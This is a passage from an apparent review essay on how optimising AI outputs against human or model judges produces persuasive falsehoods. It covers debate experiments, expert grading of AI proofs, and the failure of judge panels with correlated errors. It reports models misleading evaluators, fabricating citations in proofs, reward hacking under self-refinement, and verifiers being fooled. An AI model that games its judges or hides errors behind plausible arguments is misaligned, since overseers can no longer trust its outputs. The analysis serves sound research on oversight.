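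Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limits were part of the design. People with little time can't check every answer against a long article, and judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole story either. They added that training software commonly shortens texts, though the largest laboratories may be able to avoid this. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

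This is a reasonable defence of a weak judge, but a reviewer's lack of time does not justify withholding the story from the generator. The judges in the earlier experiments also had help that this reward model lacked, such as quotations checked against the text.

These criticisms concern why the effect arose and how general it is. The people in the study had the full passage and did accept more wrong answers from the trained model. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers would normally make sure the generator could read the text it was answering questions about. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would accept from the repaired model.

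When the false-positive rate rises, the number of persuasive falsehoods can rise or fall, depending on how many answers are wrong. With the original accuracies, a rise in the rate from 46.7% to 70.2% would increase persuasive falsehoods from about 22 to 35 per hundred answers. If the rate had risen by the same amount in the repaired run, they would have fallen from about 24 to 20, because there would have been far fewer wrong answers to accept.

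This criticism also applies to the programming result, but less strongly. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the judges. The reward also came from shallow testing like the judges'. The experiment is therefore best read as measuring what happens when a system is trained against a check about as weak as its human reviewers.

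### A lone adviser and a debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave judges difficult QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories but withheld the stories. Only the models arguing about the answers could read them. A tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

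In one version, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for an answer it had been assigned. In the other, two copies of a model debated, each defending one of the two answers. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-n selection, in which a language model that had not read the story picked the most convincing of n drafts. Because the answers were assigned in advance, selection could change only the arguments, which isolates the effect of persuasiveness. Ordinary best-of-n selection also changes how often the answer is right.

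| What the judge had | Human accuracy | Model judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 54% |
| A debate between two models | 88% | 76% |

Because the adviser was wrong half the time, accuracy in the second row is the average of the true-positive rate and 1 minus the false-positive rate. An accuracy of 78% means that people sided with a correct adviser 56 percentage points more often than with a wrong one, so they could partly tell the two apart.

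Khan and colleagues measured the effect of selection pressure with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. As the number of drafts increased, the judge's accuracy fell with a single adviser and rose with a debate. Selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on the wrong ones.

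Nobody repeated this comparison with human judges while changing only the number of drafts. The human results for one adviser and for debate both come from arguments selected from sixteen drafts. A smaller human experiment used two less persuasive models. Judges' accuracy depended less on whether the adviser was correct than it did with the stronger model, and debates led to less accurate verdicts. This fits the trend with the model judge, but the weaker models may also have been worse at finding evidence, and the questions were different.

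The researchers also read every case in which a person chose the wrong answer. With a lone adviser, 74% of the mistakes involved a judge who hadn't got the key evidence out of the adviser. The adviser would quote passages that supported its answer and avoid those that refuted it, and the judge couldn't tell whether contrary evidence existed. In debates, a second model could supply what the first left out, but the most common problem was that the model defending the correct answer chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes.

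### Rewarding correctness can also make errors harder to spot

In Wen and colleagues' control, rewarding correctness misled people much less than rewarding approval did, but rewarding correctness does not always keep outputs easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Seventy-five people then judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements.

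The model solved more problems as training went on, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later in training many became almost unintelligible. The model was clearly able to produce correct solutions and was rewarded for actual correctness, so neither flaw in the reading experiment can explain the decline.

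An overall accuracy figure like this one does not show how many wrong solutions people accepted. Wen and colleagues reported the false-positive rate separately, so the two results are compatible. In the reading control, for instance, people withheld approval when arguments were poor.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained the generator to write correct solutions that a much smaller model could verify. People could judge these about as well as solutions from before training, although the generator was less accurate than when it was rewarded for correctness alone. In a separate role, the generator learned to write wrong solutions that fooled the small model, and these became harder for people to detect over successive rounds. This finding comes from a pilot with only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results, as the researchers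 acknowledge. The main study assigned solutions at random.

### What a sound experiment needs

The generator must have enough information and ability to be right. A simple check is to give it exactly the inputs it will have in the experiment, reward true correctness and see how far accuracy rises. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved on the reading task, so their generator could learn something. But the check is much more informative alongside a run with the full text, because without that comparison a small improvement can be mistaken for the most the generator can do.

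Experimenters also need to report what each judge could see and use, including any reward model that stands in for a person during training. An appendix table in the original paper omits the story from the inputs of both the reward model and the generator, although the generator saw part of it, so a reader could not have worked out what either model was given.

The kind of help people get from an AI assistant can change how many errors they accept. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an assistant's help on cases where the assistant was unsure. When the assistant was right, showing people only the evidence it had found, along with search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the help did no measurable harm. No other form of help both raised accuracy when the assistant was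 right and avoided harm when it was wrong. Some forms raised accuracy most when the assistant was right but lowered it most when the assistant was wrong.

Two later studies suggest a similar distinction between evidence and persuasion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that drew on specific passages did not increase reliance on wrong advice compared with giving no explanation. The paper warns that selective quotation could still be highly persuasive, as it was for the lone advisers. None of these experiments varied selection pressure, but they show that a false-positive rate depends on both the judge and the material, so a rate measured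 in other conditions may not apply.

Finally, every experiment needs a control group of outputs from the same generator before optimisation, judged by comparable people who don't know which version they are reading. A second control shows people the answer without its explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used this second control in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, with 19 undergraduates judging answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the explanations helped. A study that always included explanations could not have shown this.

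This control can also show which errors an explanation exposes. Zhu and colleagues had model judges read the explanations for wrong answers that had seemed correct when shown alone. For one model's answers to school mathematics problems, the judges caught 72% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences and 60% afterwards. The students did not take part in that comparison, so it isn't known whether people would show the same decline.

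### From three minutes to a long review

Three minutes for one question can still model a careful review, because the share of the evidence a judge can read matters more than the number of minutes. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes, the readers could get through about a fifth of it, with no time left for the argument. A reviewer who has eight hours to check a research report that cites sixty papers of 10,000 words each could also read about a fifth of the evidence.

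Reviewers of real work have some advantages. They can search, return to a passage, ask a colleague or refuse to approve a claim they can't check. Specialists also know where errors tend to occur. But in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read the transcript. Combining several people's verdicts, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, helped more, raising accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Part of that gain may have come from combining different debates on the same question, a benefit that several people reviewing one report would not get.

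Other features of the experiments may have made the judges more alert than they would be at work. Wrong outputs were common, often about half of those shown, and the judges knew their job was to find errors. A reviewer who has read fifty sound reports from a system may check the next one less closely. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared tools for checking AI answers, suggests that trust and lax checking may reinforce each other, but it did not test this directly.

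The same study gives a little evidence on longer outputs. When the AI's answer was a list or summary that combined several pieces of information, people were somewhat less accurate with retrieved passages or an AI explanation than with only the source document. They also relied more on the AI's answer when they had the explanation. The differences in accuracy may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a tool that helps with single facts will also help with such answers.

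Each of these experiments asked people to judge one answer, one program or one solution. For a whole report, as with answer keys, it is also unclear which errors should make it count as wrong. The mistakes people made with a lone adviser are probably the closest parallel to those they would make when reviewing a report. An author can quote every source accurately but leave out the study that contradicts the report's conclusion, and checking each citation would not reveal the omission.

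## Expert review where no answer key exists

The human judges in the previous section ruled on questions that the experimenters could already answer. No answer key exists for a new mathematical proof or a briefing on this week's news, so researchers ask specialists to work out afterwards which outputs are correct. A persuasive falsehood is then an output that the original judge accepted but the specialists rejected.

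### How specialists reach a ruling

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, adapted the process mathematicians use to referee one another's papers. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten problems that the contributors had solved but never published. The contributors' proofs could show that a system had argued for the wrong answer, but a valid proof may differ from the contributor's, so someone has to read any proof that does.

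The editors gave each AI solution a random animal name so referees could not tell which system had written it. They recruited 30 experts from lists that the problems' authors had suggested, and sent each solution to two or three of them. Referees gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix. A correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below minor revisions, however badly written. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into one verdict.

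The blinding hid which system had written a solution but not that an AI had written it, as some of the reports show. No human proofs were mixed in, so we can't tell whether the referees would have graded a colleague's work the same way. The referees also met in person for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their reports are not fully independent.

Graders can give many more verdicts on a simpler scale. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), 13 people marked more than 5,000 AI-written proofs of competition problems as correct or incorrect. The graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They often had an official solution to compare with, and they could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain. About 10% of the proofs had two graders, and a coordinator reviewed their disagreements.

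Research mathematics takes far longer to grade. If all 30 referees attended both days of the First Proof meeting, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. The cheapest system produced its solutions for about $12 each.

### The verdicts in First Proof's second batch

The referees graded 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical fault left one system with no output on one problem. Seventeen passed, meaning the editors rated them essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

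| Problem | A: ProofCouncil | B: UCLA Moonshot | C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | D: Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
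| 6. Lattice theory | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passed | 6 of 9 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Cost of the run | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

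Only five solutions were essentially flawless. Twelve more needed minor revisions, but many of these were for missing citations or poor writing, so the number of mathematically sound solutions is closer to 17. Three of the solutions to problem 2 closely followed a published paper by the problem's author without properly crediting it. They still passed, although the editors thought a human submission that did this would probably have been rejected immediately.

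The organisers had discarded any problem that several leading models could already solve or quickly reduce to known results, so 17 of 39 does not estimate how often these systems are right about mathematics in general. System D's result is probably too low, because its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted the run.

To use these verdicts as evidence about selection, we would need to know which systems chose among several candidate solutions. System C received one prompt per problem, so any selection happened inside the model. The other three are harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times before submitting a solution. Abouzaid and colleagues name the models that each harness used but don't describe how it produced its final answer, although the code is public.

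Systems A and B relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so system C is a rough baseline for them. System B passed the same five problems as system C at 41 times the cost. System A passed two problems that system C failed, and the only problem it failed that system C passed was the one where it produced nothing. That may be a real improvement, but two problems are too few to rule out luck.

### Detail in the wrong places

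The referees repeatedly said that the solutions worked through routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. At those steps, a solution might appeal to "standard arguments" or cite a paper that did not contain the result it needed.

System C presented its solution to problem 5 as a complete proof. The proof had to establish a property at every point, but it cited a theorem that gives the property only at almost every point. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. On problem 4, the same system quoted a theorem practically equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. Its solution to problem 8 was clear until the crucial step, which consisted of one vague paragraph and several irrelevant citations to important works.

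A spot check can miss errors that are concentrated in a few hard steps. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, of which 38 are routine and correct and two are hard and wrong. A reviewer who checks five steps at random has a 24% chance of checking at least one of the wrong ones. Specialists do better largely because they know in advance which steps ought to be hard.

A judge could also easily have preferred the wrong answers to problem 3, which asks for which probabilities a certain inequality always holds. Nobody knows the full answer. System A passed by proving the inequality for some probabilities and finding counterexamples for others. Systems B and C claimed to settle all probabilities and failed, because they relied on lemmas that their cited sources did not contain. One of system C's lemmas was a version of an open conjecture. The two false solutions would have seemed the most complete to someone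 who did not look up the citations.

Some rejected solutions were openly incomplete. System A's solution to problem 4 stated clearly that it did not establish the main result, and system B's solution to problem 5 acknowledged its gap. Such solutions fail to solve the problem, but they are hardly persuasive falsehoods, because they give a judge no reason to accept them as complete. Systems B and C have the same number of passes, yet system C's failure on problem 5 was much more likely to mislead a reader. Solutions that disclose their gaps are fairly rare. Among more than 1,700 incorrect proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and one model, o3, produced all but five of those.

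### Seven hundred problems and an AI screen

Unlike First Proof, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used a separate judge to screen solutions before human experts reviewed them. The researchers ran a Google system on 700 questions marked as open in a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model wrote the solutions, another component checked them in ordinary language, and mathematicians graded those that passed.

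According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the system, called Aletheia, writes a new solution whenever its verifier finds a critical flaw. It stops when the verifier accepts a solution or when it reaches a limit on model calls. Aletheia does not pick the best of a fixed number of candidates, but a judge still selects its solutions, because it accepts only those in which the verifier found no critical flaw.

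| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that the AI verifier accepted | 212 |
| Accepted solutions that people could grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Meaningfully correct (included in the 63) | 13 |

At least 137 of the 200 graded solutions, or 68.5%, were persuasive falsehoods. Allowing only for sampling error, the rate for similar problems would be between about 62% and 75%. Another 50 solutions were technically correct, meaning valid on some reading of the problem, but did not settle the question Erdős meant to ask. Counting those as wrong too raises the share to 93.5%, so the standard of correctness affects the result far more than sampling error does.

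At most 637 problems ended without an accepted solution that the graders found technically correct, and at least 137 of those ended with an accepted wrong one. The whole procedure therefore failed in a persuasive way on at least 21.5% of the problems it didn't solve correctly. We can't calculate the verifier's false-positive rate from these numbers, because that would require knowing how many wrong solutions it rejected along the way.

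The verifier could have produced this result without being very lenient. If it accepted 5% of wrong solutions, and the system wrote five independent solutions to a problem it could not solve, the verifier would have a 23% chance of accepting at least one. Selection does worst on problems that the generator never solves (see the section on theory), and a list of open problems probably contains many of these.

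Feng and colleagues found that expert time was the bottleneck, and they graded in two stages to save some of it. Screening with a verifier helped by cutting 700 problems to 212. But the published grades cover only solutions that passed the screen, so they don't show how many correct ones the verifier rejected. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, warn for related reasons against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs.

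Showing that a result is new can be even harder than showing that it is correct. Of the 13 problems that Feng and colleagues list as addressed, eight already had solutions in the literature. They first counted one of those eight as new, then reclassified it as a rediscovery a week after posting the paper.

A proof checker could replace much of this reviewing. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, object that First Proof's verdicts are subjective and that experts must repeat the work for every new system. They instead require solutions to 68 open Erdős problems to be written in Lean, so that software can check each step. This works only for problems that can be stated in Lean, and a system may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. A person must also confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, or a valid proof could fail to solve that problem,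 as happened with those 50 Erdős solutions.

### Selected proofs against unselected ones

Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade both selected and unselected proofs for 60 competition problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem, and the experts graded all eight. The same model then judged the proofs and chose one per problem. The experts did not see the AI-written summaries of possible flaws used elsewhere in the project, because o4-mini wrote those too and they might have biased the comparison.

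| How the returned proof was chosen | Correct according to the graders |
|---|---|
| One proof, no selection | 26% |
| Yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 7 | 36% |
| Best method of comparing proofs in pairs | 47% |

Selection helped, but the gains from yes/no verdicts and scores stopped growing after about five candidates, while the gains from pairwise comparisons kept growing up to eight. On the full set of 152 problems, pairwise ranking again raised accuracy by 17 points.

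The gain from yes/no verdicts is smaller than the judge's ability would suggest. On a different set of problems, o4-mini judged 81% of its own proofs correctly. If it recognised correct and incorrect proofs equally well, and all problems were equally hard, the odds formula from the theory section would predict about 60% accuracy after selection. The actual figure was 36%. Zhou's code experiment had a similar shortfall, probably because the generator could not solve many of the problems.

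Accepted errors may have increased even while accuracy improved, as in the invented example in the first section. The graders' verdicts alone aren't enough to tell whether this happened, because it also depends on how o4-mini judged each wrong proof.

Expert grading also reveals errors that an answer key misses. When graders read proofs that had led to correct final answers, o3's accuracy dropped by almost 30 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8. The two models would have scored about equally against an answer key.

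For writing, the evidence points the other way. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024), a language model repeatedly revised essays in response to scores and comments from a second model, the judge, which used the same grading criteria. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose and diverged from those of human raters. Model size and the amount of context the writer and judge shared both affected how far the scores diverged. No training took place, so revision alone can apparently inflate a judge's scores. But the human raters assessed essay quality, which is a looser standard than whether a proof is correct, and a high score for a mediocre essay is not necessarily a persuasive falsehood.

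### When experts disagree

Dekoninck and colleagues found that two graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both marked. They calculated from this that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that the graders erred independently and were equally likely to err on correct and incorrect proofs.

However, they also report that most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. If all of them did, each grader missed roughly 8 or 9% of the flawed proofs and never marked a sound one as flawed. When counting persuasive falsehoods, missing an error is more worrying than rejecting a sound proof. Errors that both graders missed would count as agreement, so the true miss rate could be higher.

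Selection might also favor proofs whose flaws are hardest for graders to see. If so, some of the improvement from 26% to 47% would not be real, but probably not most of it. If graders missed 9% of the flawed proofs in the unselected group, they would have to miss about 35% of the flawed proofs in the selected group to account for the whole improvement.

Claims about current events are harder to settle. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge individual claims from AI answers about politics. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On about 300 test claims, α was only 0.39 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51). The experts agreed much more on what kind of source an answer had cited (0.83) and even on whether the answer was politically neutral (0.72).

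An α of 0.39 can look better when reported as percent agreement. About 20% of the test claims were unsupported, so two experts giving random verdicts in those proportions would disagree on 32% of them. The observed α implies that the experts disagreed on about 0.61 × 32%, or 20%, and so agreed on about 80%. An expert who marked every claim true would also have matched about 80% of the final labels. Correct and incorrect proofs were almost equally common, so by the same calculation the 90.4% agreement on proofs corresponds to an α of about 0.80.

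Most of the disagreement came from how strictly the experts applied the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly believe the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most". Under the rules, experts were to mark a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and to mark ambiguous claims true. This is a sensible way to avoid unfair accusations, but it reduces the number of falsehoods counted. A senior expert settled the disagreements, which gave each disputed claim a single label but did not remove the ambiguity.

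Wilde and colleagues also had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was either right or had identified a real ambiguity. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. The 60% includes an unknown share of ambiguous claims, so it is not the experts' error rate. But it does show that always accepting the experts' verdict would sometimes give the wrong answer.

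This review could not have found persuasive falsehoods, because the fact-checkers saw only claims the judge had rejected. They would also have needed to examine claims both sides had accepted, as with a flawed answer key.

### Small samples and missing comparisons

Most of these studies lack a comparison group. The Erdős study has no expert grades for first attempts, so its 68.5% does not separate the effect of repeated selection from the errors a single attempt would have contained. First Proof has one unselected system, but its harnesses differ from that system in much more than selection. Only the Open Proof Corpus compares selected and unselected proofs of the same problems, and it uses one generator, at most eight candidates and mostly secondary-school competition problems. Its full comparison covers 60 problems, so the difference between 36% and 47% is six or seven proofs.

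A better study would have experts grade random samples of first attempts, selected outputs and outputs the judge rejected, all from the same system, without knowing which group each output came from. The number of labels needed depends mainly on how rare the errors are. Researchers could also add outputs with known errors to estimate how many errors the experts miss, since they can't estimate this from agreement between experts.

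## Checking with judges that took no part in the selection

Expert review is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second model, called a held-out judge, to rescore outputs that were selected using a first judge or produced by training against it. If an output scored well because of a quirk in the first judge, a held-out judge without that quirk should score it lower. This check can be run on any task because it needs no answer key.

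What a second acceptance is worth depends on how the two judges' errors are related. The odds formula from the section on theory becomes

odds after both accept = odds after the first accepts × TPR₂ / FPR₂

where TPR₂ and FPR₂ are the held-out judge's rates on the outputs that the first judge accepted. If the judges err independently, these are just the held-out judge's ordinary rates. If they tend to accept the same wrong outputs, FPR₂ is higher than the ordinary rate. In the extreme case, the second judge accepts everything the first one did, and its verdict adds nothing.

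### Wrong answers that transfer

Zhou ran this check on his self-play experiment, in which Qwen3-4B learned from its own verdicts on school mathematics problems. Other models judged the answers it gave before and after training. The panel in the last row consists of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, and accepts an answer only if all three do.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | TPR − FPR, before and after |
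|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (judged its own answers) | 65%, 91% | 0.31, 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, 57% | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76%, 92% | 0.21, 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59%, 83% | 0.36, 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57%, 77% | 0.38, 0.17 |
| Panel of three families | 44%, 55% | 0.31, 0.09 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B had influenced the training. The published rates imply that answers accepted unanimously by the panel, which covered three model families, were correct about 31% of the time before training and about 23% afterwards. Since 20% of all answers were correct after training, unanimous approval was by then almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

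The table shows the mildest of three runs, so the rise of only 9 points in Llama's false-positive rate there doesn't show that Llama was largely unaffected overall. The panel accepted 65% of wrong answers on average over the three runs. Because it accepts an answer only when every member does, Llama must have accepted at least 65% on average too.

Errors also transferred in the other direction. Qwen3-4B rescored answers from three of the runs in which Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge. Qwen's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in the two runs where Gemma's judge–truth gap had grown, and was 31% in the run where the gap had not grown.

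Using the panel as the reward did not help. When Zhou trained the generator to satisfy all three judges, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which was outside the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. It is an imperfect outside check because the generator and one of the panel's judges are also Qwen models.

### Why combining verdicts does not remove a shared error

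After self-play, the three judges' acceptances of wrong answers were positively correlated, with pairwise coefficients of 0.29 to 0.38. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent at the same individual rates. Most of the panel's failure therefore follows from how lenient each judge had become. Before training, the overlap was larger relative to chance. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, while multiplying the three rates in the table gives 24%. On programs from an untrained model, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong ones, 2.4 times what independence predicts. Judges evidently share many errors before anyone optimises against them.

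Zhou gives a general argument for why no way of combining such verdicts solves the problem. Zhou assumes that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks and is never less likely to accept a more plausible one. The argument covers any rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, such as majority voting, unanimity or weighted voting. When a wrong answer becomes more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept it, so the panel does too. If the answer is so plausible that every judge is nearly certain to accept it, the panel is also nearly certain to accept it. Optimisation moves wrong answers towards that level of plausibility.

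In an invented example, half of the wrong answers are clumsy, and each judge accepts 10% of them. The other half are plausible, and each judge accepts 90%. The judges' verdicts are independent within each half. Optimisation then makes all the wrong answers plausible.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 97% |
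| All three | 36% | 73% |

Someone who knew only the 50% rate and assumed independence would expect the unanimous panel to accept 12.5% of wrong answers at the start. If each judge also accepts 90% of correct answers, correct and optimised wrong answers get the same patterns of votes, so no rule based on the votes can separate them.

The argument depends on the premise that the judges respond only to plausibility. If one judge runs the code or looks up a citation, its rejections carry information that the others' verdicts lack. Under a unanimity rule, one such rejection is enough to reject the output, but under a majority rule the other judges could outvote it.

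### How often judges make the same mistakes

Adding judges can make a panel accept more errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones.

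A majority vote amplifies the majority view. If 60% of judges would accept an answer, a majority of nine will accept it 73% of the time, and if 40% would, 27% of the time. More votes therefore help to reject errors that fool a minority of judges, but make errors that fool most judges more likely to be accepted. By the odds formula, accepted answers become less reliable when the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor than the true-positive rate. Here it grew by a slightly larger factor (5% against 3%), and the accuracy of the final answers changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The effect of adding judges therefore has to be measured for each task.

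Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the best models from competing companies often make the same mistakes. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and two judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

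By these figures, when one of the three judges picks the wrong response, a second judge picks it too about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that the first judge was right would rise from 92% to about 99% when a second judge agreed. With the observed correlation, it rises to only about 95%.

Hossain and colleagues also express this as the number of independent judges that would estimate the average error rate equally precisely:

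effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so it counts as 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges count as 1.4. The formula for this effective number measures the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Adding five smaller models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, against 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

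Part of the correlation between frontier judges may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that pick the better response appear to err together. If 4% of the labels were wrong and two judges each made independent mistakes on another 4% of the pairs, each would show an error rate of about 8%, and their errors would have an apparent correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed their estimate for the ten-judge panel. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels matter much less for them than for frontier judges.

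A low average correlation doesn't prove that a panel is sound either. In another experiment, one group of judges had a strong bias towards one position. The researchers reversed up to 20% of the labels on pairs of responses where this group had favoured the correct response, so that its choices now counted as wrong. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The errors had become concentrated in that group, which an average over all pairs of judges can hide.

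Two other papers suggest the same thing. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models voting among several LLMs and finds that combining their votes improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models from two vendors, a different kind of automated grader. Both kinds made errors in the same places and agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper's results don't establish why. The automated judges may share a bias, or the human raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the rubric.

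### Judges that answer first

Zhou found one kind of judge that rarely accepted the wrong answers from self-play. He first told Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. He then required it to write down its own answer, with the self-play answer still in view, before comparing the two, and counted an acceptance only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%.

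That test included only about 90 wrong answers, so a rate of 1.2% means the judge accepted roughly one of them. But the rate was about the same on the full test set when the judge solved the problems without seeing the generator's answers, and the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

Zhou attributes the drop to having the judge commit to an answer first. But the decision rule also changed, from the judge's own score to whether two answers matched. In the experiments with Gemma's answers, the judge that solved the problem could also write up to 2,048 tokens, while an ordinary judge could write up to 256. The combination clearly works on these problems, but the separate effect of each change is unknown.

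The false-positive rate of such a judge has a simple limit. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must have reached the same wrong answer, which means it got the problem wrong. On problems where the generator's answer is wrong,

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. The observed rate is lower because two wrong answers often differ. The 71.9% rate under the earlier instruction is ten times the limit, so the judge can't have been comparing the answers with solutions it had found independently, and seeing the answers must have influenced it.

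The limit offers little protection when the judge is bad at solving the problems itself. Zhou applied the rule to best-of-16 selection on programming problems, where the judge committed to its own solution before judging a program. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the judge–truth gap for the selected programs fell from 38 to 23 points. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points.

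The rule may be of limited use when the judge is a far better solver than the generator, as it was in the mathematics experiment, where the generator's reasoning was turned off. Anyone with such a judge would do better to use the judge's own answers than the generator's. The judge is still useful for measurement, because it can reveal wrong answers that another judge accepted.

Correlated errors also weaken the limit, because it depends on how often the judge solves the problems that the generator got wrong. If a judge solves 90% of all problems but fails on exactly the 10% where the generator fails, the limit is 100%.

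*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) in effect tested this on a large scale. The study used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

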